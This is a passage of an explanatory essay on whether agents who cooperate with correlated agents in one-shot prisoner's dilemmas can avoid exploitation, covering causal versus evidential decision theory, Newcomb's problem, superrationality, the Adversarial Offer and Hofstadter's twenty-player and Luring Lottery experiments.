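# Can an agent that cooperates with correlated agents avoid being exploited?

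## What it means for a cooperator to be exploited

In decision theory, an agent cooperates when it gives up something of its own to benefit others, and defects when it keeps it. The choice is interesting when the others would gain far more than the agent gives up. Suppose each of two agents can give up something worth 1 to itself to provide the other with something worth 100. If both give, each ends up 99 better off. But they cannot talk or make binding promises, nobody will enforce repayment, and they will never deal with each other again.

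In standard game theory, an agent in that position has no reason to give. The giver loses 1 for certain, and a recipient who keeps everything does better still. Some philosophers and decision theorists disagree, arguing that if the two agents decide in similar ways, an agent that gives should expect the other to give as well, and so comes out ahead. The dispute is mostly about what makes a choice rational, but it is also partly about the word "exploited", which can refer to several different bad outcomes.

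### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for such cases is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves serious time. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence is the cooperative move here and confession is defection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Row's listed first:

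| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row is one unit better off defecting whatever Column does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

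Howard gives two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move. Defection also has the better worst case, a payoff of 1 compared with 0 for cooperation. He thinks dominance is the most powerful of these arguments, and it doesn't require Row to know Column's payoffs or to assume that Column is rational.

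It does, however, require Row to compare outcomes within a single column of the table, holding Column's move fixed while she varies her own. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, treats this as the assumption that separates Nash's kind of reasoning from its rivals. If Row thinks that Column will probably do whatever she does, she will compare the top left cell with the bottom right one instead, and cooperation gives her the better outcome of the two.

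### Benefit, cost and dependence

Let *b* be what an act of cooperation gives its recipient, and *c* what the cooperator gives up. If each player gets 0 when both defect, then a player gets *b* − *c* when both cooperate, −*c* when only she cooperates, and *b* when only she defects. This is a prisoner's dilemma when *b* > *c* > 0. Howard's table uses *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, and adds 1 to every payoff.

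The general definition of a prisoner's dilemma only ranks the four payoffs, so a player may lose more by cooperating against a cooperator than against a defector. In an exchange, though, a player who cooperates always gives up *c* and the other player always gains *b*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep the cap or give it away. Here *c* is the value to a player of the cap they own, and *b* is the value of the cap they would rather have.

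In a symmetric game, Row can measure both *b* and *c* on her own scale, because *b* is also what she receives when Column cooperates. She can therefore compare them without asking whether a unit means as much to Column as it does to her. When the agents want different kinds of thing, it is much harder to say what "worth 100 to them and 1 to me" means. Oesterheld (2017) uses those same figures in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* for an agent that can serve either its own values or other agents', and acknowledges that such comparisons are difficult.

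What remains is the connection between the players. Write P(C|C) for the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and P(C|D) for the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. The degree of dependence, δ, is the difference:

δ = P(C|C) − P(C|D)

Agents are correlated, in the sense used here, when their decisions are evidence about one another although neither decision causes the other. δ is 0 if Column's thinking has nothing to do with Row's, and 1 if he is an exact copy of her, deciding deterministically in exactly the same circumstances.

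The probabilities are Row's degrees of belief, not frequencies in a record of past games. They express what she would conclude about Column if she learned her own choice. Oesterheld points out that if two very similar agents made the same choice in every game, the record would show no correlation between them, because neither agent's choice ever varied.

Decision theorists disagree about whether she may use it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. Row's move doesn't affect what Column does, so a causal decision theorist assigns the same probability *q* to Column cooperating whether Row cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected value of *qb* − *c*, and defecting has an expected value of *qb*. Defecting is better by *c* for any value of *q*, which restates the dominance argument in terms of expected value.

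According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what she should expect given that she does it. Her expected payoff is P(C|C) × *b* − *c* if she cooperates and P(C|D) × *b* if she defects, where the probabilities are those of the other agent cooperating given her own choice. EDT therefore favors cooperating when (P(C|C) − P(C|D)) × *b* is greater than *c*.

Defenders of functional decision theory reach a similar verdict by different reasoning. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure and ask what would follow if that procedure returned "cooperate" instead of "defect". If Column runs the same procedure on the same problem, his answer logically must match Row's, much as two calculators show the same figure for the same sum. It is less clear how far this link extends to procedures that are only similar, because the theory has no settled formal statement.

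### Losing a game, losing on average, and inviting attack

A cooperator is most plainly exploited when it cooperates in a particular game and the other player defects. This is one-off exploitation, the outcome in Howard's table where Row gets 0 and Column gets 3. It is worse for the cooperator than having someone else enjoy a benefit without contributing to it. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "foul-dealer", whose defection leaves the cooperators worse off than if everybody had defected. A lone defector in a two-player dilemma always does this. In larger groups, a free rider, who takes the benefits of cooperation and defects whatever correlated agents do, may leave the others with a good part of their gains.

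One-off exploitation describes a single result, so it doesn't show that the cooperator chose badly or should choose differently next time. Suppose *b* = 100 and *c* = 1, and Row believes that Column will cooperate with probability 0.6 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects, so that δ is 0.5. By the evidential calculation, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 1 = 59 if she cooperates and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if she defects. Cooperating is much the better policy by her own reckoning, even though, if her beliefs are right, she will suffer one-off exploitation in four out of ten such games, losing 1 each time while Column gains 100.

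If Column instead cooperates with probability 0.1 whatever Row does, cooperating is worth 9 to Row and defecting is worth 10. Cooperating is then a losing policy, because on average she gives up more by cooperating than she gains from correlated cooperation. Her average payoff is still positive, but lower than if she defected. This can happen without anyone scheming against her, for example if she overestimated how much Column thinks like her.

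Causal decision theorists will object to the more favourable calculation. In their view, every cooperator in a one-shot game gives up *c* and gets nothing for it, since Column would have made the same choice anyway, so every policy of cooperating there is a losing one. Playing the game and counting the winnings won't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Oesterheld observes that if he cooperated against an exact copy of himself and won money, causal decision theorists would reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have paid more.

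A policy is exploitable if another agent can profit by arranging for the policy's holder to lose in expectation. This depends on what others could do once they understood the policy, so a policy that gains against the present population may still be exploitable. The clearest example comes from games between computer programs that can read one another's code. A program that cooperates with everyone does well among its own kind, but any program that detects this and defects will take the full benefit from it every time.

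Howard described a program without that weakness. It reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. He imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five of one that always defects, each playing every other once. The defectors score 9 points each. The self-recognising programs score 13, because each gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors. A small group of invading programs cannot exploit a population of these copies either, and would do badly in it.

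Howard's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It defects against a copy with a few extra spaces in one line, although the two work in the same way. Howard described cooperating with a wider range of opponents, without being exploited by those that don't recognize the program in return, as a genuine problem. His programs also have an advantage over most correlated agents because they inspect the opponent before they move. An agent who merely believes that a distant stranger thinks as she does can't check this before acting.

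### Other reasons to cooperate

People cooperate for many reasons that have nothing to do with correlation, and the argument is easy to confuse with these. Repetition is the most familiar. If Row and Column will meet again, Column can punish a defection today by defecting tomorrow. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, whose first round had programs play each other 200 times, the most successful strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who always defects, tit for tat is the sole cooperator only in the opening round. What limits its losses is retaliation, and a game played once leaves no room for that. (A fixed and known number of rounds doesn't help in theory: each player has reason to defect in the last round, then in the one before, and so on back to the start.)

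Reputation extends the same mechanism to third parties. Oesterheld mentions an experiment in which Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma varied with subconscious cues that their reputation might be at stake, such as a video image of another participant. A contract works more directly. If it penalizes defecting by more than *c*, Row does better by cooperating whatever Column does.

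Altruism also changes the payoffs, by changing what the players care about. If each player cares about the other's payoff exactly as much as her own, she values mutual cooperation in Howard's table at 4, a split outcome at 3 and mutual defection at 2. Cooperation is then the dominant choice, and there is no longer a dilemma. This is why the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma have to include everything a player cares about, including other people's welfare. It is also why cooperation in a laboratory is weak evidence of how people reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but there seems to be no suggestion that they do so because of the argument from similarity.

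A causal decision theorist can accept every one of these reasons, because each changes either what Row's act causes or what she wants. Correlation changes neither, and it matters only when the other reasons are absent, which is rare in ordinary life. Oesterheld himself thinks that interactions between people on Earth are usually repeated and allow mutual influence, and that people seldom face a one-shot dilemma against someone they know well enough to count as strongly correlated.

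### A short history of the argument

Howard credits the argument to Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966 but did not press it and later supported another solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it up in 1977. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis argued that because the players are symmetric, reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions, even in a game played only once.

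A related puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if he foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is two Newcomb problems side by side, since each player can give up a thousand dollars so that the other gets a million. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld reports, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes, which corresponds to defecting, and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

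Douglas Hofstadter gave the cooperative argument its best-known name, superrationality, in *Scientific American* in 1983. He reasoned that rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, and that once they see this, they should choose the answer that is best when everyone gives it. In Fourny's formal version for symmetric games, superrational players consider only the outcomes in which all make the same move, and pick the one with the highest payoff. Gary Drescher developed the argument at greater length in *Good and Real* (2006), calling it "subjunctive reciprocity", and used it to argue that an egoist has a reason to behave altruistically towards other people.

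In 2017 Oesterheld argued that if the universe is large enough to contain very many agents who reason alike and will never interact, their weak correlations may add up to a reason for each to serve the others' values. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on ECL up to 2025, although the centre does not currently count it among its research priorities.

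## Two similar players in a single game

Suppose that Column is an exact copy of Row and that both decide deterministically in exactly the same circumstances. Then either both cooperate or both defect, so Row can't be the only cooperator, and one-off exploitation cannot occur. Oesterheld describes Row's decision as a choice between a world where the algorithm that her brain implements returns "cooperate" and a world where it returns "defect". Since *b* is greater than *c*, Row is better off in the world where both cooperate.

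Both conditions matter, because the copies' choices can differ if each tosses its own coin or if one reads a note that the other never sees. When both conditions hold, the choices are very tightly linked. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does, so he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the result. He grants that it isn't true causation, but thinks it guarantees results just as well.

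Few agents are exact copies of each other. A near-copy may have forgotten some childhood memory, be better at basketball, or have read the rules of the game in a different typeface. Oesterheld argues that such differences hardly matter, because the correlation stays strong as long as the differences don't affect how the agents reason. When they do, Row can no longer rule out the outcome in which she cooperates and Column defects, so she has to weigh it against the other outcomes.

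### How much similarity is enough

For the evidential calculation it helps to count the thing that each player starts with, which adds *c* to every payoff and changes no comparison. A player then gets *b* if both cooperate, *c* if both defect, 0 if she alone cooperates, and *b* + *c* if she alone defects. Row's expected payoff is P(C|C) × *b* if she cooperates and P(C|D) × *b* + *c* if she defects, so cooperating is better, as before, when

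δ*b* > *c*

For perfect copies, δ is 1 and the condition reduces to *b* > *c*. In Oesterheld's example, each agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, so δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and *b* has to be more than 5/3 of *c*.

Take *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, and let the similarity vary:

| Chance that Column does what Row does | δ*b* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
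| 100% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

At 80 per cent, Row does better by cooperating, but she still meets a defector in one game out of five. In those games she gets 0 and Column gets 7. A policy of cooperating includes these games because she can't identify them beforehand. At 65 per cent, P(C|C) is 0.65 and P(C|D) is 0.35, and Row does better by defecting. If she believes the figure is 80 per cent when it is really 65, she will expect cooperating to earn her 1 more per game than defecting, but it will earn her 0.5 less.

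When *b* is very large compared with *c*, cooperating is the better policy even if the players are only slightly similar. With *b* = 100 and *c* = 1, δ only has to exceed 0.01, so it is enough for Column to match Row 51 per cent of the time. If Row always cooperated, she would then suffer one-off exploitation in 49 per cent of her games, but on these figures she would still do better than by defecting.

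Even if Column is likely to cooperate, Row has no self-interested reason to do so unless their choices are correlated strongly enough. Suppose again that *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, and that Column cooperates with probability 0.95 if Row does and 0.9 if she doesn't. The difference, δ, is only 0.05, so Row expects 4.75 from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting. Oesterheld says that even if a game's organiser had told him that the players think alike, he would not treat his own decision as near-conclusive evidence of theirs.

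### The causalist case

None of these figures affects the dominance argument. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, Row gains 2 by defecting whatever Column does, even if the two players are perfectly alike. A friend who could see Column's choice and cared only about Row's winnings would hope that she defects, whatever Column had chosen.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, strengthened this case by explaining in detail why the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and leaving it gives his partner a million. Like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, a prisoner can't affect whether he gets a million himself. The only apparent difference is that the chooser's million depends on a prediction, while the prisoner's depends on his partner's choice.

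Lewis removes that difference in stages. The prediction can come after the choice, provided the choice can't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could have justified one. Simulation is the obvious process of this kind, with a replica of the chooser facing a replica of the problem. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is another person in the same predicament, such as his partner.

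Even a poor replica can give the agent evidential reason to leave the thousand. Lewis averages her degree of belief that the replica will match her if she takes the thousand and her degree of belief that it will match her if she leaves it. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. Since *r* is *c*/*b* and the average equals (1 + δ)/2, this condition is equivalent to δ*b* > *c*.

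After showing that the two problems are the same, Lewis gives the causalist answer to both. He holds that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the prediction is, and to defect however alike the partners are, because a prisoner who defects is a thousand dollars better off than he would otherwise have been. Leslie complains that Lewis doesn't accept the force of his own points about replicas. Others have questioned whether the two problems are equivalent. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel, 1991) maintains that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side. José Luis Bermúdez has also challenged Lewis's argument, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends it. This disagreement has little effect on the dispute about cooperation, since the same two ways of calculating expected value conflict in the prisoner's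 dilemma whether or not it counts as a Newcomb problem.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) is the newest defence of the causalist answer. Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted so long because philosophers haven't considered concrete cases, where common-sense intuitions clearly apply. He therefore describes predictors that could be built today, which use ordinary statistical patterns among people and are right just often enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. He expects readers to agree that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes, and he argues that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is right for the same sort of reason. This is an effective challenge to evidentialists because the condition δ*b* > *c* applies to weak correlations as much as to strong ones. Anyone who finds it compelling to cooperate with an exact copy but silly to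 cooperate with a statistically similar stranger has to explain the difference.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that, on a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would itself be conscious. The chooser then can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and Neal argues that in this case even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Oesterheld points out that this works only if the simulated chooser cares about the money paid to the real one. If two copies each care only about their own money, being unsure which copy they are gives them no causal reason to cooperate.

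### Who ends up richer

The standard challenge to causalists is to ask why they aren't rich if they are so smart. People who take one box tend to leave with a million, and people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Similarly, if the other player's choice matches Row's 80 per cent of the time, Row averages 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica makes this challenge. She takes one box on a game show where the predictions are 90 per cent reliable, and over many plays she would average $900,000. Chloe, who takes both, would average $101,000. Erica concludes that Chloe's bad luck was predictable from her way of choosing.

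Chloe answers that the comparison is unfair, because Erica has more money put in front of her. Applied to the dilemma, this means that cooperators prosper because they face better opponents, and defectors do worse because they face worse ones. Her remedy is to compare the two choices against the same run of opponents. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and 80 per cent matching, that gives:

| | Against the opponents a cooperator meets (80% cooperate) | Against the opponents a defector meets (20% cooperate) |
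|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4 | 1 |
| **Row defects** | 6 | 3 |

Defecting is worth 2 more in each column. On this view, the cooperator's average of 4 is respectable only because she drew favourable opponents, and she would have averaged 6 against them by defecting. An evidentialist will reply that the 6 is not available. If Row defects, she should expect the opponents in the right-hand column, so it doesn't help her that defecting does well against opponents she won't meet. Her realistic choice is between 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

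The disagreement here is about which cells to compare, and the averages can't settle that. Lewis conceded this in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). His reply to the challenge was that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, so causalists never had a choice about whether to have a million. Since a good enough predictor could presumably enrich people for irrational choices on any theory of rationality, he asked whether evidentialists must also accept this excuse in principle. He found that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. The story contradicts itself, because once the chooser believes him, the choice he rewards is good evidence of a million and is therefore rational by those standards. An evidentialist can therefore never expect irrationality to pay, whereas a causalist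 can, and Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate.

The pull towards cooperation may come from a different game, one that is repeated. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* uses results from game theory to argue that taking both boxes is right for a single play and taking one is right when the game repeats indefinitely. That might explain why long-run averages seem so persuasive, but it doesn't answer Erica. She uses the long run to picture the probabilities in one choice, and she doesn't suppose that today's choice affects tomorrow's prediction.

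### Cooperating by prior commitment

A causal decision theorist will arrange to cooperate with copies of herself in one situation, when she can commit to it before she is copied. Oesterheld imagines that Omega, a perfectly trustworthy predictor, tells an agent in the morning that it will copy her atom for atom that night and have the copies play a game of this kind the next day. Omega also leaves her a self-hypnosis manual that lets her commit to any action.

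Suppose she follows CDT and doesn't care about her copies' winnings. She knows that tomorrow no copy will have any causal influence on another, so all of them will defect unless she acts today. Omega will copy her as she is tonight, so if she commits herself to cooperating before then, she causes the copies to cooperate too. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and a single copy, this raises her payoff from 2 to 5, so she should be willing to pay up to 3 for the manual. She would prefer to bind only the copy and defect herself, but Omega would copy that plan too.

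Causal decision theorists accept this, and many make the same recommendation about Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that under causal decision theory, a chooser should commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, and pay for the commitment if necessary, but should take both boxes if she chooses after the examination. An agent who expects many such problems could replace separate commitments with a general rule of acting, from now on, as she would today have wanted to commit herself to act.

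But the protection only covers players whose decisions she can causally influence. These include copies made from a later version of her, but not a copy made last week or a stranger who happens to reason in the same way, since nothing she resolves today affects how they decide. For the same reason, Oesterheld says, a causal decision theorist's commitments wouldn't generally lead her to cooperate with agents in other parts of a large universe. An evidential reasoner can take all of these players into account, provided she still thinks her choice is evidence about theirs.

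### A game that costs the causalist money

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and defects against her twin gets 2 when she might have had 5. But nobody has taken the difference from her, and she can say that she did as well as she could against that opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case without that excuse. In their Adversarial Offer, an agent who follows CDT gives money to someone else although she could have walked away.

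A seller offers two boxes, and a buyer may buy one for $1 or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no randomising device that the seller can't predict.

The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. She receives $1 and expects to pay out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so her expected profit is $0.25. The buyer's expected loss is the same, so he declines both boxes if he follows EDT.

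Under CDT, he values each box by the probability that it already contains money, whatever he does now. The seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, so at least one box contains $3. The probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least half. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose, agrees with the seller that it is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

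This is an exploitable policy in the strict sense. The seller has a motive to seek out causal decision theorists, whatever decision theory she holds herself. She also doesn't need to be right 75 per cent of the time. A seller who was right 55 per cent of the time could put $2.10 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. The buyer would value the better box at $1.05 or more, but would get back about 95 cents on average.

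Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer decides on Tuesday whether to buy a box. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he can't bind himself on Monday to decline. He treats his future choice like any other event and expects to lose 25 cents by it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

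### What causalists can reply

The seller only needs to predict the buyer better than chance, and people are bad at being unpredictable. This weakens the objection that no seller could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. They add that a seller could predict a deterministic computer program perfectly by reading its code. Neal is sceptical about a related problem, "Newcomb insurance", which involves a sequence of choices. He argues that nobody could set it up by ordinary means, and that in a version with simulated thoughts, CDT gives a sensible answer once the chooser has found a way to settle his unstable preferences.

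That instability also arises in the Adversarial Offer. As the buyer leans towards one box, the other begins to look better. Some causalists advise deliberating until your preference settles, and Gallow's character Chloe tries this in a game with two doors. A bot predicts each player's choice from brain scans, with 80 per cent reliability, and $100 is behind the door it doesn't predict. Chloe settles on a half chance of choosing each door and expects $50. Erica points out that this random choice also happens in Chloe's brain, so the bot may be able to predict its outcome. If so, Chloe will average $20. The same correction applies to the boxes. A buyer who is evenly balanced between them still thinks each has a half chance of holding $3, and so still buys.

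A real coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. But Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that standard CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing it, and at most makes him indifferent. If the seller could see him reach for a coin, she could also respond by emptying both boxes, and then tossing it would be a bad idea by CDT's standards too.

Causalists might also say that an agent's advice to herself may reasonably change over time. This happens under EDT too, for instance in XOR blackmail or in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. There, an evidential reasoner would pay to commit herself to taking one box before she saw the contents, but would take both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the parallel up to a point. But the chooser in the transparent problem sees the money between the two decisions, so her choice stops being evidence about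 it, and nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday.

The more promising replies change the theory. A buyer could act on Tuesday as he would have committed himself to act on Monday, and so refuse the 20-cent deal. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections about ECL, also notes that updateless and "resolute" versions of CDT escape this trap. But according to Oesterheld and Conitzer's analysis, a buyer who changes only this much still loses money on average when he faces the boxes with no earlier decision. The change also has odd effects. If the predictor examines him on Friday, whether he should take one box or two on Saturday could depend on whether he had a trivial choice to make on Thursday, such as whether to eat a peppermint.

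The buyer could also avoid the loss altogether by considering several sets of probabilities for the boxes, instead of one, and judging each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty according to at least one set, so he declines both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Oesterheld and Conitzer say, and he would still defect against his twin, because defecting is better by *c* under every set he considers.

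So the Adversarial Offer shows that ignoring correlations doesn't make an agent safe from exploitation, since the buyer loses money by ignoring one. But it doesn't follow that she should cooperate. Declining the boxes costs the evidential buyer nothing and helps nobody else, whereas cooperating with a twin means giving up *c* because of what the choice indicates about the twin. A defender of cooperation therefore has to argue that such evidence can justify giving something up as well as refusing a bad bargain.

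## Hofstadter's twenty players

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter tried the argument for cooperating on twenty of his friends, with money from *Scientific American*. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints the column in which he described the game and their answers. He asked each friend for a single letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against each of the nineteen others. A player's payoffs in each pairing were:

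| | The other plays C | The other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | $3 | $0 |
| **Player plays D** | $5 | $1 |

If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. In his letter, Hofstadter told the players to win as much as they could for themselves, without caring who came out ahead, and not to consult anyone. He also told them they were all very bright, and about equally so.

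Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator got $3 from each of the five other cooperators, for a total of $15. Each defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. A cooperator who had defected instead would have got $39 if everyone else had chosen the same way. Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate, and the result dismayed him.

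### The reasons the players gave

Most of the defectors whose reasons Hofstadter quotes relied on some form of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more than the other. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since nothing he did would affect anyone else's choice. Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once.

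Hofstadter gives reasons for three of the six cooperators, and none of them used his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would enjoy $3 that he had earned by cooperating more than $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal, which is a concern for reputation that any causal decision theorist could share. Chris Morgan thought that nobody could anticipate the others, so he flipped a coin, and it told him to cooperate. (Hofstadter did consider whether similar players should randomise. If both players in a pairing cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars. That comes to $2.25 with a fair coin and rises to $3 when both are certain to cooperate.)

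Scott Buresh came closest to the superrational argument but still defected. He assumed that everybody went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against six or seven cooperators would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. He treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about what the others would do. Hofstadter objected that people who think like Buresh will also do his calculation and defect.

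### What the cooperators could have expected

Hofstadter compares the problem to long division. Two schoolchildren who live far apart and divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Rational players should likewise give the same answer to his letter, so a player only has to ask whether she prefers $57 or $19. He thinks she should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already on her desk in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her opinion of what other pupils wrote, without imagining that their papers have changed.

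For this to work, the players must rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter's letter didn't bring that about, and he later wished he had included a paragraph saying that the players were all very rational and should decide by reasoning alone. That paragraph probably wouldn't have helped much, because calling everyone rational only links the choices of people who already agree about what rationality requires. A player who thinks that reason favours defecting will expect other rational players to defect, and the more rational she thinks they are, the more confidently she will expect it.

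By the evidential calculation, cooperating was also better only if the players' choices were strongly linked. A defector got $43 from a group with six cooperators in it. To do better by cooperating, she would have needed at least fifteen cooperators among the other nineteen, which would have earned her $45. So she had no reason to cooperate unless her doing so was evidence that about nine more people were cooperating. The simple condition δ*b* > *c* doesn't apply exactly here, because cooperating costs $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector. But if each opponent is as likely to match her cooperation as her defection, the probability of a match has to exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent, which means δ has to exceed about 0.43.

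One of Hofstadter's friends who had no idea how the others would choose would have had no good reason to believe in a link that strong. Suppose she thought every proportion of cooperators from none to all equally likely, and treated her own choice as a sample of one. By Laplace's rule of succession, she should give another player a 2/3 chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 1/3 chance if she defects, so δ is 1/3. She would then expect to earn an average of $2 per opponent by cooperating and about $2.33 by defecting, so she should have defected even if she was an evidential reasoner.

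Knowing more about people in general would have further weakened the link between a player's own choice and the others' choices. After about seven calls, Hofstadter had five defectors and two cooperators, and he asked what could justify extrapolating to roughly fourteen defectors and six cooperators, which was the exact final result. A player who started out ignorant and then heard about those seven calls should put the chance that another player cooperates at 0.4 if she cooperates and 0.3 if she defects, so δ falls to 0.1. A player who knows a stable pattern in people's choices can easily predict the group, so she learns little about it from one more choice.

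Anyone who cooperated expecting $57 was therefore wrong about δ, which is a factual mistake about the other nineteen players. The inference from a high δ to cooperation could still be sound. Causalists reject that inference, but they reject it even for perfect copies, so the result is not a new argument for their view. It is strong evidence against Hofstadter's assumption that twenty bright friends would reason the same way.

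We also can't calculate δ from the results, because it depends on what a player should have expected before the answers came in. The results would give a slightly negative δ, since each cooperator had five cooperators among her nineteen opponents and each defector had six. That difference arises in any group that contains both kinds of player, because nobody plays against herself.

### Doubt and the Luring Lottery

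Similarity can also undermine cooperation, as Hofstadter came to see through an argument with Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialises in logic. Wolf imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who don't push get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should not push. Wolf said he would push, even if the others were all logicians.

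Holding back is the better bet only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nineteen others hold back. If each of them has an independent 12 per cent chance of pushing, that chance is about 9 per cent. A player who notices herself hesitating may also infer that the others are hesitating, which gives her more reason to push, and the others can reason the same way. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and observed that quick thinkers may give in to it sooner than slow ones.

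He then ran a much larger game with readers who had been given the superrational argument. His June 1983 column announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim any number of entries on one postcard. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each had rolled a die with 6,667 faces and submitted a single entry only if a chosen face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex, a number so large that the prize came to nothing.

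The lottery was a poor test of how many readers accepted the argument, because those who rolled the die and lost had no entry to send. A few wrote to tell Hofstadter they had done so. Many of those who did enter seem to have been competing to name the biggest number. But the outcome was bound to be bad unless readers' choices were almost perfectly correlated, since a single postcard claiming a million entries cuts the prize to a dollar or less.

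### Whether people treat their own choice as evidence

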